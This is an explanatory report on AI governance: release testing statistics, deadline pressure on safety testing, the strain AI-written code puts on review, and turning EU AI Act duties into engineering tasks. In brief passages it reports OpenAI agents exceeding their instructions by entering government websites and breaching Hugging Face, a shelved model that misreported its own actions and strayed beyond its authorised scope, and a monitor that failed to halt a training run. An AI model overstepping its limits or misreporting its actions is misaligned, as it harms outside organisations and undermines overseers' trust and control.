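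1. The team tests the exact version that customers will use. A change to the model, instructions, tools or settings requires a new test.
2. Someone outside the team draws 1,120 different prompts at random from the last three months of customer messages and removes identifying details. The team does not see them before the test.
3. An answer is harmful if it denies a refund the customer is legally owed, gives unsafe instructions for a product or reveals another customer's data. Two trained people mark each answer separately, and a third settles disagreements.
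4. The version passes with 22 harmful answers or fewer, which keeps the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval below 3%. It fails if even one answer reveals another customer's data.
5. After a failure, the team must change the system and record the change before it tests again, with new prompts.
6. The team keeps the prompts, answers, marks, settings and version identifiers.

A reviewer can check compliance by counting the marks, comparing the version identifier with the one in the deployment log, and reading a sample of the answers. Customers' data has a separate condition because a leaked address and a clumsy refusal count equally in an average rate.

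The team can meet this rule, but an assistant with a true rate of 2% would give about 22 harmful answers on average and pass only about half the time. For a four-in-five chance of passing, the team needs either a true rate of about 1.7% or a larger test of about 2,050 prompts, which would raise the limit to 46 harmful answers. The team and the reviewer should discuss this before they agree on the rule, because they have to choose between improving the assistant and paying for more testing.

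The calculation also assumes that the prompts are independent and resemble what customers write. Running the same 200 prompts six times would produce 1,200 answers but cover only 200 situations. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, separates a system's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Repeated runs help estimate both, but only new prompts can show how the assistant handles situations outside the test set.

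Using a second model to mark the answers would save most of the labour but introduce another source of error. If that model wrongly flags one harmless answer in a hundred, it adds about one percentage point to the measured rate, enough to turn 2% into 3%. Nubank's automated marker disagreed with human analysts far more often than that, though on questions about service quality. People should at least check every answer the model flags and a random sample of the rest.

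### How technical governance staff have to be

Nobody needed to write code to find the fault in the 3% rule. Azelya Tanriverdi, director of data privacy at the credit-rating agency Fitch Ratings, argues more broadly in an opinion piece for the IAPP that most AI governance consists of work privacy staff already do: clarifying who is accountable, asking why a system exists and what data it uses, and making sure it doesn't hurt people. She has never used the programming language Python. She accepts that someone has to understand model drift (the decline in a model's accuracy as conditions change) and check fairness measures, but tells her readers "it might not be you", as long as someone accountable provides the answers.

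Writing for the IAPP, Casey Flores, an information security analyst at the clothing company Tailored Brands, argues that privacy expertise is "not sufficient" because assessing an AI system requires a detailed understanding of how engineers built it. He proposes dividing the assessment among specialists in privacy, security and risk, but acknowledges that this can produce conflicting advice. The privacy team might ask for data to go in a separate table while the security team approves the original one, leaving the project lead to make sense of both responses.

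Both writers rely on specialists to supply what the governance officer lacks, but the review by Deng and colleagues gives reasons to doubt that this always works. In interview studies from 2021 to 2024, many product managers and compliance staff felt unprepared to express governance goals in a form that developers could implement. In workshops, product managers and designers who tried to set requirements for fairness testing underestimated the resources needed and the technical difficulties. Data scientists and engineers often had no training in explaining fairness audit results to compliance staff. *MARLA* (2026), a proposal for how regulators could learn from AI testing, argues that turning a duty under the EU AI Act into a test takes legal, technical and domain expertise, and that communication is worst where legal and technical work meet.

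Engineers may also not know what a fairness test measures. Four of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, published between 2021 and 2025, found that practitioners who wanted to use fairness software did not understand the difference between common measures such as disparate impact and equal opportunity. Disparate impact compares how often each group gets the favourable result. Equal opportunity compares how often people who deserve that result get it. Suppose an AI assistant handles refunds for 100 customers writing in their first language and 100 writing in a second language. In the first group, 60 customers are owed a refund and 54 of them get one. In the second, 40 are owed a refund and 36 of them get one. Nobody else receives a refund. The assistant is fair by equal opportunity, since 90% of the customers owed a refund in each group get one, but not by disparate impact, since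 54% of the first group and 36% of the second get a refund. An engineer who reports that the system "passed the fairness test" may have used either measure. In a 2023 study, many practitioners ran every measure in the software without knowing what each one meant.

Other studies found similar problems. Some participants tried to remove bias by deleting the column that recorded a person's sex, although other data can reveal a person's sex and the deletion makes the bias harder to detect. Researchers watched data scientists trust charts they did not fully understand and use them to explain away a model's suspicious behaviour. A 2023 study found that practitioners often lacked a basic understanding of differential privacy, a technique that adds random noise to results so that nobody can tell whether a particular person's data is included.

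These findings weaken Tanriverdi's argument at its most important point, because good questions help only if somebody can recognise a bad answer, and the engineer may be as unsure as the person asking. But the findings don't show that every governance officer should learn to program. The evidence comes mostly from interviews, which can't establish whether better-informed officers make better decisions. Technical knowledge may be more necessary with generative AI, which policy officers and designers in several recent studies found more opaque.

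At a minimum, governance staff should be able to read a test result, trace it to the version tested and notice what the test left out. For the 3% rule, this means asking how many prompts the team used and knowing why the number matters. Staff can learn this through training or by shadowing a team. For fairness measures, privacy techniques and any system that could cause serious harm, they also need a colleague who can inspect the logs and repeat the calculations, and who does not report to the team under review. Otherwise they are relying on the team's own account of its work.

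### Questions to answer about any team under review

A governance officer should be able to answer these questions in plain language, with the team's help, and say which record supports each answer:

1. Which results does the team get credit for, and which of them might suffer if the system became safer?
2. Which test results would stop a release, and who can overrule them?
3. Which exact version will users get, and is it the version the team tested?
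4. What has changed since the last approval, including instructions, tools, feature flags and the supplier's model?
5. How many different cases did the test include, how many failed, and what range of true failure rates fits that result?
6. Who or what marked the answers, and how often do human reviewers disagree with those marks?
7. What data can the team not see, and which risks has it been unable to test as a result?
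8. What would it cost to repeat the full test, and which changes are serious enough to require it?
9. How quickly could the team undo the release, and which effects could nobody undo?

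## How deadlines, competition and budgets limit oversight

A reviewer who can answer all nine questions still needs time to act on the answers, and the technical team needs time to fix the problems the reviewer finds. Launch dates, competition and tight budgets reduce that time, often without anyone deciding to weaken oversight.

### A fixed launch date shortens testing

Most testing happens near the end of a project, so if the launch date cannot move, every earlier delay reduces the time for testing. Suppose a team plans eight weeks to build an assistant and four weeks to test it and fix the problems they find. If building takes ten weeks and the company has already announced the launch date, that 25% overrun halves the time left for testing and fixes.

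The 1,120-prompt test from the retailer example takes two people about a week to mark. If the assistant fails, the team has one week left to find the cause, change the system and repeat the week-long test. The team will probably ask for an exception. Whoever decides has to weigh a missed launch, which is certain and public, against a harm that may never happen. Governance staff can anticipate this by asking, when they first see the project plan, what will be cut or delayed if building takes longer than expected.

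In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing, reported that testers had only days to evaluate the company's new o3 model. GPT-4 had been tested for six months. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, people involved in the work said that tests had become less thorough and had too few resources, and sources attributed the hurry to competition with Meta, Google and xAI. Johannes Heidecke, then head of safety systems at OpenAI, replied that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said that automated testing had made its evaluations more efficient.

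That reply has some merit, because a computer can run tests overnight that once took people weeks. But some tests are hard to automate. To find out the worst that someone could do with a model, testers may fine-tune it (train it further on specialised data) and ask outside experts to judge the results. OpenAI had committed to specialised tests for misuse such as the development of biological weapons, but the Financial Times reported that the company had run them only on older, less capable models. The safety report for o3-mini, a smaller model, described how GPT-4o did on a biological task after fine-tuning but gave no such result for newer models. OpenAI answered that no standard requires fine-tuning and that it documents its methods openly. The missing result is better evidence than the number of days because readers can check the published report.

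A company that spends an extra month on tests may lose customers to rivals, but it would lose far fewer if every company delayed by a month. Executives can therefore want the whole industry to slow down and still hurry their own launches. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown and that OpenAI's Sam Altman backed the plan.

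Laws can help because they bind competitors too. In several studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, practitioners used existing and expected regulation to persuade their companies to invest in responsible AI. When the Financial Times published its report, companies like OpenAI had made only voluntary commitments on safety testing to the US and UK authorities.

### Testing a version that customers will not get

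A team that is short of time may start testing before the model is finished. If a test takes two weeks and the launch is two weeks away, testers have to start today on the current checkpoint while engineers keep training the model. The Financial Times report described this practice at OpenAI. A former technical employee called it bad practice, and OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models.

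Nearly identical versions can behave differently, as Anthropic found when it added one line to its programming assistant's instructions. But if every late change required a full new test, a team might never finish, because each repair would mean testing again from the start.

A workable compromise is to run all the tests on the checkpoint, then repeat the quick, automated ones and a sample of the slow ones on the release version. If the results differ by more than chance would explain, the team repeats all the slow tests. The team should also list what it changed between the two versions, since the quick tests can miss changes they do not measure. For example, a test of reply length will not show that the model has become more willing to answer dangerous questions about chemistry.

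### Governance work needs the same engineers

Deng and colleagues found that more than 120 of their 161 studies included complaints that responsible-AI work ranks below other development. Managers assign software engineers and data scientists to the core model first, which leaves few people to run fairness tests. Model developers or product teams also set the timelines and budgets that responsible-AI teams have to work within.

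Participants in studies by Lancaster and colleagues (2024) and Smith and colleagues (2025) named unreasonable time limits as a major obstacle. Under these limits, practitioners checked systems for bias only superficially, though they could have analyzed them more deeply with more time. In two other recent studies, responsible-AI teams wanted outside experts to help evaluate a model, but the budget was too small and the experts' schedule did not fit the project's. Leaders often resisted such work when it would cost money or delay a launch. These pressures were worse at startups. In a 2021 study by Crockett and colleagues, people at small companies understood why testing for bias mattered but could do little of it because they were struggling to keep their companies alive.

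Most of these accounts come from people who do responsible-AI work, and few professionals think their own department has enough staff. A product manager might describe the same decisions as sensible priorities. Some studies from 2024 and 2025 report improvement as companies create dedicated roles, though practitioners still describe large staffing gaps between responsible AI and core development.

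Part of the problem is that the engineering budget covers work that governance staff require. When they write a rule that takes an engineer two weeks to carry out, they may have no idea how much work it involves, and the engineering manager has every reason to postpone it. A governance task is much more likely to get done in a busy month if the project plan assigns it a named engineer and a number of hours.

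Practitioners in several studies also feared that lack of time was turning their work into box-ticking, and they often wrote documentation only for compliance. The half-empty templates described earlier may therefore come from teams that would have taken the questions seriously if they had had more time.

### What companies reward

Employees who want a promotion have a reason to prefer launches to reviews. A launch has a date, an audience and people who can take credit for it, but when a review prevents a harm, usually nobody can prove that the harm would have happened.

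The evidence that deadlines, competition and budgets weaken oversight is mostly indirect. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported that Jan Leike had left OpenAI, where he led alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend. Fortune later reported that his team never received the 20% of computing power that OpenAI had promised it. Deng et al. found studies in which practitioners said their colleagues avoided responsible-AI work and chose projects with more resources.

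Companies can change what they reward. In some recent studies, employers had begun to judge certain practitioners partly on the quality of their documentation for continuous evaluation, and those practitioners kept it up although it was laborious. In two studies, work on explaining models' decisions also gained support once managers saw that customers wanted it. But rewarding documentation may produce more documents without anyone reading them, and practitioners in many studies warned that arguments based on profit tend to produce superficial compliance.

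### More code than people can review

AI coding tools have added a newer kind of pressure. Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, a proposal that colleagues can review before it becomes part of the product. Many companies rely on this review to catch security flaws and policy violations as well as bugs.

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of doubling their productivity with AI within twelve months, measured by the number of pull requests each engineer merged per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

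The company reached the target in the tenth month. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, and by the end the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces. The total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

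| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| A review by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

Unreviewed code grew more than these percentages suggest, because the total number of pull requests also grew. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. At the rates in the table, the number that people reviewed more than doubled, from 89 to 211, but the number that nobody reviewed still rose from 11 to 99.

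A policy that "a person must approve every change" would not have prevented the other shift, toward approvals without comments, because those approvals satisfy the policy. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while silent approvals roughly doubled. Some of the silently approved changes may have needed no comment, but governance staff who rely on code review as a safeguard should track the share of changes with written comments as well as the share with approvals.

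The study's quality measures are more reassuring. Developers did not have to undo or repair merged changes more often than before. But He and colleagues treat these measures as coarse, and the measures detect some faults better than others. Customers report a broken payment page within minutes, and an engineer reverses the change. But if a change makes the system keep customers' addresses for longer than the law allows, nothing breaks, and the change may stay in place for years. The flat rates are therefore good news about bugs that engineers notice, but much weaker evidence about the problems that governance staff look for.

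The study covers one company with unusually good conditions, including AI tools without spending limits, so its gains are probably near the top of what others can expect. Developers also chose when to start using AI. When He and colleagues compared them with coworkers in the same month, their main estimate of the gain was 1.46-fold, less than the full doubling. Output barely changed when the officer announced the target, but it rose as each developer started using the tools. A company that sets no target may therefore put just as much pressure on its reviewers by giving developers the tools.

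If changes arrive faster than people can review them, either the changes wait or the reviews become less thorough. He et al. mainly saw less thorough reviews. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites 2025 figures from Faros AI, a software vendor, that show longer waits. In this data on more than 10,000 developers, teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, while review time rose by 91% and the number of bugs by 9%.

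A governance backlog grows when changes arrive faster than reviewers can handle them. A reviewer who can handle ten changes a week and receives eight will keep up. If the engineering team's output triples to 24, the backlog grows by 14 changes every week, and after ten weeks it contains 14 weeks of work. Working a little faster won't stop the backlog from growing, so somebody has to decide which changes can go ahead without a governance review.

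A few people may account for much of the shortfall in human review of AI-assisted code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that develop AI. Pull requests with traces of AI use were less likely than others to get a human review, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a small number of very productive contributors caused it. For people operating fleets of AI agents, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Staff may follow stricter rules for a company's internal code, but governance staff with little time could still start with the heaviest users of AI agents.

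### David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI

In an Atlantic essay on 3 October 2026, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", David Robinson announced that he had left the company. According to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* (2026), he had worked there for three and a half years, overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches and helped draft the preparedness framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks from its models. This work probably gave him a close view of how the company's launch dates affected its safety work.

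Robinson blamed the pace of work rather than his colleagues, whom he called smart and hard-working. He wrote that OpenAI fails to take enough care "as the company sprints from one launch to the next". He also criticized what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which the company releases a system, looks for problems and then improves the safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his objection that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" that grow in scale as systems become more capable. He wants AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where layers of backup and slow planning keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster.

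According to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a rather sensational Chinese account, Robinson's essay also said that constant launches kept people at OpenAI so busy sprinting that they rarely had a chance to consider major changes. He added that, to his knowledge, he had never met a colleague there with practical experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. If he is right, time pressure shortens the tests for one model and also keeps staff from improving the tests for the next.

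An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Constantin reports that OpenAI told Bloomberg it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models.

On 28 September, five days before the essay appeared, OpenAI announced that it was holding back a new model called GPT-6.1 Astra. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) describes the decision as a delay, while Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) reports that OpenAI would not release the model. Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (2026) reports that it had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One tested whether the model stayed within the scope the user had authorised,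 and the other tested how it reported its own actions. The model had been due in ChatGPT and OpenAI's programming assistant the following month. A week before the announcement, the company had also paused training of its most advanced models.

Giving up a major launch is expensive, so this is evidence that a bad test result can stop a release at OpenAI. In 2025, testers' doubts had not stopped the flattering ChatGPT update. But OpenAI gave up this launch under unusual scrutiny. It had just disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without authorisation, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. Caution is easier for a company when the public is demanding it, so the decision doesn't show how OpenAI treats a doubtful result without outside scrutiny.

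Robinson's essay is one former employee's judgement, and the shelved model does not disprove it. A company can stop a launch when a test clearly fails and still leave too little time for tests that would find less obvious problems.

### When quick releases are safer

Iterative deployment makes faults easier to trace, especially when each release is small. If a fault appears after a team changes one thing, the team knows where to look. A team that launches three months of changes at once has to search through all of them, and some may cause trouble only in combination.

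Real use also exposes faults so rare that tests usually miss them. Suppose a fault affects one conversation in 1,000. A test with 200 prompts has an 18% chance of including at least one case. If the assistant handles 100,000 conversations a day and the team sends 1% of them to the new version, as Nubank did at first, the chance of at least one case within five days is over 99%, and the fault would affect about five customers in that time. With a full release, it would affect about 100 customers a day.

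This argument supports releasing small changes to a small number of people, and only if the team can detect failures, limit the harm and reverse the release. It does not justify cutting tests before releasing a new frontier model to millions of people, because the new model may differ from the old one in thousands of ways.

Reversing a release means undoing its effects as well as restoring the old version. A team can withdraw an AI assistant's badly worded greeting within minutes, after only a few customers have seen it, but if the assistant has shown a customer's address to a stranger, restoring the old version can't undo the disclosure. A company that publishes a model for anyone to download can't recall the copies.

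The team also has to detect failures before it widens the release. The five customers in the example are useful only if one of them complains and somebody connects the complaint with the new version. A customer who writes in a second language and is denied a refund sees only that one refusal, which may look normal. Someone has to compare refund rates across languages to find the unfairness. If the team makes that comparison once a quarter but extends the release to everyone after five days, the small first stage doesn't protect customers from this unfairness.

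Limiting a release to 1% of customers limits harm only if the customers are the ones at risk. An AI agent with internet access can damage organisations that never agreed to take part. Robinson's main example was the breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026. It happened during testing, so a gradual release to customers could not have contained it. 华尔街见闻 also recounts a later failure from his essay, in which a monitoring system raised an alarm about a model in training but did not shut the model down, and two and a half hours passed before someone stopped the run by hand.

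Engineers can often change a release so that it meets the conditions. When the retailer raised its refund limit from €50 to €150, it could not count on recovering mistaken payments. It could have capped the total the assistant paid out each day, set the tool to switch off at the cap, and compared refund rates by language every evening. With those safeguards, trying the change on a few customers would have been reasonable. If engineers cannot limit the harm this way, the tests must be finished before the release, even if that delays the launch.

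## How to turn a rule into engineering work

A manager can assign a governance task to an engineer only after someone has worked out what the engineer should build. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos did this for the EU AI Act at the startup where Jarvers is the AI governance officer. They used insider action research, in which a researcher tries to solve a problem at their own workplace and studies the attempt. The startup sells software that supports training and work in industry. None of its products are in the Act's high-risk category, which carries the heaviest duties, but its managers wanted to be ready in case a future product was.

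### From the AI Act to a list of tasks

Jarvers worked directly from the legal text, because the official standards that should turn it into technical specifications were still unfinished. Articles 9–15, 50 and 72 and Annex IV seemed most relevant to developers. After consulting legal scholars about unclear passages, Jarvers set aside the duties that concern company leaders or outside inspectors, which left 14 requirements in six groups: technical documentation, data governance, risk management, transparency, performance evaluation, and human oversight and monitoring.

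Jarvers then met twice with the chief technology officer (CTO). At the first meeting, Jarvers got approval for a workshop and agreed with the CTO on why the company was preparing early. At the second, they checked that each requirement was relevant to the developers' work and chose the workshop participants.

The workshop took place in November 2025 and lasted 90 minutes, the most management would pay for. Jarvers fitted it into a planning session that was already scheduled. Three AI engineers, four other developers and a product owner (the person who decides what the team builds next) took part. After a short presentation, they split into three groups, each with two of the six subjects. For every requirement, the group wrote down what the team already did, what the product and the developers needed, and what the team could do to comply. An outside co-facilitator watched for people who held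 back ambitious ideas and could ask them to imagine an unlimited budget.

All eight then placed the proposals on a chart of impact against effort, discussing each one until they agreed. Afterwards, Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos refined the proposals and drew up a 12-month plan with the CTO. The company entered the actions as tickets in Jira, the software it uses to plan its other development work. A ticket describes one task and shows who is doing it and whether it is finished. The two researchers then followed three of the tasks for eight weeks.

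Other companies could choose the relevant articles more systematically. In *Operationalizing the EU AI Act in Agile Software Development*, Schrader, Schön and colleagues (2026) rated every article of the Act on technical, legal and organisational grounds and kept those that scored high on at least one. They turned these into 12 guidelines, each small enough to fit into a meeting or document the team already has. One such document is the "Definition of Done", a list of conditions every change must meet before it counts as finished. Because the list applies to every change, it suits recurring duties better than a ticket, which a team closes only once. In a survey and 11 interviews, practitioners found the guidelines relevant and easy to understand, but how feasible they seemed depended on the organisation's maturity. The researchers recruited most participants through their own networks and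 asked for opinions, so the ratings do not show that teams using the guidelines comply better.

### What the developers thought of the rules

Some requirements matched what the developers already wanted. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to keep logs, and the team had wanted better logs because customers often described errors incompletely. The duty to tell customers about product changes also fit the team's effort to communicate with them better.

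The team already met other requirements without thinking of them as law. Jarvers checked whether the startup's chatbot identified itself as AI and found that it had a name similar to a well-known chatbot's, a familiar AI icon and an opening message warning that AI can make mistakes. Checking and documenting this took about two hours, and the product did not change.

The developers saw technical documentation, data governance and risk management as paperwork. They looked for risks whenever they debugged, tested or reviewed code, and thought a formal process would mainly serve auditors. They were also unsure what the law required for data governance. All three subjects were in the chart's high-effort, low-impact area, called the "Money Pit". Transparency and human oversight were in or near "Quick Wins".

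Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos conclude that developers judge a duty by who benefits from it. Duties that help users or developers ranked above those that help auditors and regulators. This is plausible, but the ranking came from eight people who build the product. Someone injured by a faulty product might have ranked risk management differently.

After the workshop, seven of the eight participants still agreed that governance competes with product quality for time and resources. But some had become friendlier towards governance, and one now saw it "less like a necessary evil". Four wanted developers and the governance officer to decide and implement new requirements together, two wanted to take part in the implementation, and nobody wanted only to be informed.

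Participants filled in the survey before leaving and signed it, knowing a colleague would read it, so some of the friendly comments may reflect politeness. Politeness can't explain the complaint about time, which later events supported. The developers wanted better logs, but the logging work nearly lost its place in the schedule. It ran into a technical problem on its first day, and the CTO allowed only one more day for it because a longer delay might have meant missing a delivery to a customer.

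The study covers one small company that had chosen to prepare early and already held two certifications. It had eight participants, compared with an average of 12 in the workshop studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed. Jarvers also had a professional interest in the workshop's success. The outside co-facilitator and Papakyriakopoulos, who has no connection with the company, could reduce this bias but not remove it. Eight weeks is too short to find out whether developers keep documents up to date. The two surveys asked the same questions about attitudes, but the paper gives no before-and-after scores.

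The study also had no comparison team that received the 14 requirements as a finished task list from its governance officer. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos admit that any compliance consultant might have suggested the same actions. The study is good evidence that a small team can get from legal text to usable tasks with one short workshop and some preparation, but weak evidence that the tasks were better because developers helped to write them.

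### What the AI Act requires now

Eight months after the workshop, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Tell people that they are dealing with an AI system (Article 50) | 2 August 2026 |
| Mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video (Article 50) | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market by then |
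| Logging, documentation, risk management, data governance and human oversight for high-risk uses such as credit scoring (Articles 9–15, Annex III) | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices (Articles 9–15, Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |

Article 50 covers ordinary chatbots as well as high-risk systems, so the startup's two-hour check now documents that it meets a current legal duty. Cobalt, a law firm, notes that the European Commission has published guidelines on these transparency duties.

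A high-risk system on the market before its deadline has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A team that relies on this exemption needs a record of the design as it stood on the deadline and of every later change. If an assistant's instructions change every week, somebody also has to decide when many small edits add up to a significant change.

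Each ticket should name the legal article it implements, the person who last checked the law and the date of the check, because old dates can remain in guidance for a long time. For example, Schrader and colleagues still give 2 August 2026 as the start of the high-risk duties in a paper from the month after those duties were postponed.

### Logging, from legal text to stored evidence

Article 12 of the EU AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, requires that a high-risk system be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people notice when the system may have become dangerous or changed substantially, and let both the company that made the system and the one using it monitor how it works. As a guide by the aai-institute points out, the Act does not list the data to record, so a developer who receives only the article has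 to guess what to log.

Governance staff can turn the article into a plain requirement that the company be able to find out, for any answer the system gave in the past six months, what the user asked, which versions of the model and instructions produced the answer, what the system then did, and whether a person corrected it. The period is six months because a company using a high-risk system must keep its logs for at least that long. The requirement includes versions because the Act has rules on substantial changes. To investigate a wrong refund, the retailer in the earlier example would need to know whether the assistant's limit was €50 or €150 that day.

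Draft standards call for logs of routine operation, automated checks and human interventions, according to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an overview by a German technology association. For an error, the log should include its severity and what the system tried next. These standards matter because the law presumes that a company complies if it follows an official harmonised standard. But the European logging standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), was still a draft out for comment in May, and *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that neither it nor the related international standard was final. A team can use the drafts as a checklist if it notes which version it used.

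The developers themselves needed the logs to diagnose errors. "Now we can trace exactly what happened", one of the startup's AI engineers said once the logs were running. But debugging and compliance need slightly different logs. A developer may be satisfied with a sample of conversations from the past two weeks, which wouldn't help anyone investigate a complaint from four months ago.

The startup's first action was "Set up Langfuse instance". Langfuse is free software that records a language model's inputs and outputs. Two developers spent 32 hours on it and connected it to the live product. But a ticket with those words, taken literally, is finished as soon as Langfuse runs. A better ticket would require the developers to record every model call, tool use, error and human correction, with the time and the version identifiers. It would also state who may read the logs, which personal details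 to mask and when to delete the records.

The ticket also needs an acceptance test, a check that the work must pass before the team can close it. For this ticket, the test could have six parts:

1. A tester runs 20 conversations on the release version, including a failed tool call and an answer that a person corrects. A colleague who did not build the logging then reconstructs all 20 from the log alone.
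2. An engineer edits one line of the instructions, and the next log entry shows a new version identifier.
3. An engineer switches off the logging program, and the team receives an alert within five minutes.
4. An employee without permission tries to open the log and fails.
5. A search for the test customers' names and addresses finds nothing.
6. An engineer restores one day's records from the backup and confirms that the system keeps records for six months.

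The company should store as evidence the test results, the identifier of the version tested, the storage settings and a short table that matches each purpose in Article 12 to the log entries that serve it. It should keep these with the ticket, where a compliance officer can find them after the developers have left. The team should repeat the test whenever it changes the logging.

Checking the ticket against the full article can also save work. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos report one remaining gap in the startup's logs, which identify the customer organisation but not the individual who verified a result. Article 12(3)(d) requires logs to identify that individual for certain high-risk systems, but the full text at artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* shows that the paragraph applies only to remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. A company that sells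 industrial training software therefore does not have to close this gap. Closing it would have meant rebuilding part of the login system and collecting more personal data about customers' employees. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, an unfinished internal company guide, wrongly lists the biometric rules as minimum requirements for all high-risk systems.

### Technical documentation, which developers thought nearly worthless

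Documentation can go through the same stages, but the developers' need is almost missing.

| Stage | Technical documentation |
|---|---|
| Legal text | Article 11 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to write it before the system goes on the market, keep it up to date and make it clear enough for authorities to check compliance |
| Plain requirement | An inspector who has never met the team can find out how the system works, how the team tested it and what has changed since |
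| Developers' need | "Negligible", in the startup's case |
| Ticket | Draw the system's architecture and name the person who will keep the drawings current |
| Acceptance test | An engineer from another team answers five questions from the documents alone, such as where the system stores customers' data |
| Stored evidence | Dated documents with the identifier of the release they describe |

At the startup, Jarvers interviewed three developers and drew the system's architecture with them at three levels of detail, from its users and connections down to the internal structure of its main parts. This took about eight hours and covered only part of what Annex IV requires. The developers accepted that the drawings might help new colleagues or customers, but they did not think this justified the effort, and they worried about keeping the drawings up to date.

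A team can reduce the work by generating documentation from records it already has. In the startup's own list, parts of Annex IV recur under product changes, performance tests and cybersecurity. A script could collect the release notes, test results and security measures at each release, so that nobody has to write them twice. But the script cannot supply the reasons for a decision. A version history shows that the team replaced its model in May, but seldom why the team considered the new model safe enough. The person who made the decision has to add a few sentences explaining it at the time, because they may not remember their reasons a year later.

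Governance staff can also explain who relies on the documents. An inspector cannot question every developer or read all the code, so they rely on the documentation to judge whether the system is safe to sell. If another company turns an AI system into a high-risk one, the European Union's amendment usually requires the original provider to give that company enough technical documentation to comply. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos found that developers engaged more sincerely with documentation as a way to understand and improve their system than as proof for outsiders. But governance staff shouldn't overstate the benefits to developers, because the startup's developers had already considered them and found them small, and they would notice if someone presented a legal duty as a favour.

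The remaining work needs an explicit budget. If updating the documents takes two hours per release and the team releases every two weeks, the updates take 52 hours a year. A manager who sees this number can postpone a feature, release less often or hire help. The budget should cover someone who understands both the law and the system, a combination that *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (2026) describes as rare among both developers and lawyers.

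Small companies also have to decide whether to wait for the simplified documentation form promised in the Act. According to Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, the Commission had not published it twenty months after the Act's enactment. The July amendment still instructs the Commission to create the form and extends it to somewhat larger companies. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes these as companies with fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. Companies that want to give less detail must use the official form, so they cannot safely write a short version of their own. But almost any form will have to cover how the system works and how the team tested it, so a team can collect that material now and leave the layout until later.

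### How the translation goes wrong

A ticket can stop reflecting what the law requires as people shorten and reword it. One safeguard is to show the ticket and its acceptance test to a lawyer who was not at the workshop, and ask what a team could leave out and still pass. With "Set up Langfuse instance", a team could leave out nearly everything in Article 12. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos acknowledge that a workshop does not guarantee the developers' ideas will satisfy the law.

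The law can also change after the team writes a ticket. The startup planned to base its monitoring of products after sale on a Commission template that did not yet exist. The July amendment dropped the plan for a binding template, and the Commission now has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance that includes a voluntary template. A team with a ticket to wait for the template could sit idle until then, even though high-risk providers need a monitoring plan with or without it.

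Developers may do the convenient duties and leave the rest. A chart of impact and effort works for choosing product features because a company can decide never to build the ones in the "Money Pit", but it cannot drop legal duties that way. The startup avoided neglecting any of its 14 requirements by giving each one a first action, including the unpopular ones. Other teams can use the chart to decide the order of the work and how to do it, as long as each binding duty has a deadline that the ranking cannot change. Somebody should also speak for people outside the company when the group estimates impact, since a risk to them may not appear in any bug report.

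Governance staff sometimes pass legal uncertainty on to engineers. One workshop participant complained that the requirements "could mean everything and nothing", even though Jarvers had simplified them. For example, Article 10's data governance duties cover only test data if a high-risk system is developed without training a model. A lawyer has to decide whether this exception applies to a product built on a model that another company trained. If it does, developers may need to do little more than keep a good catalogue of test data. Otherwise, they may need information that only the supplier has.

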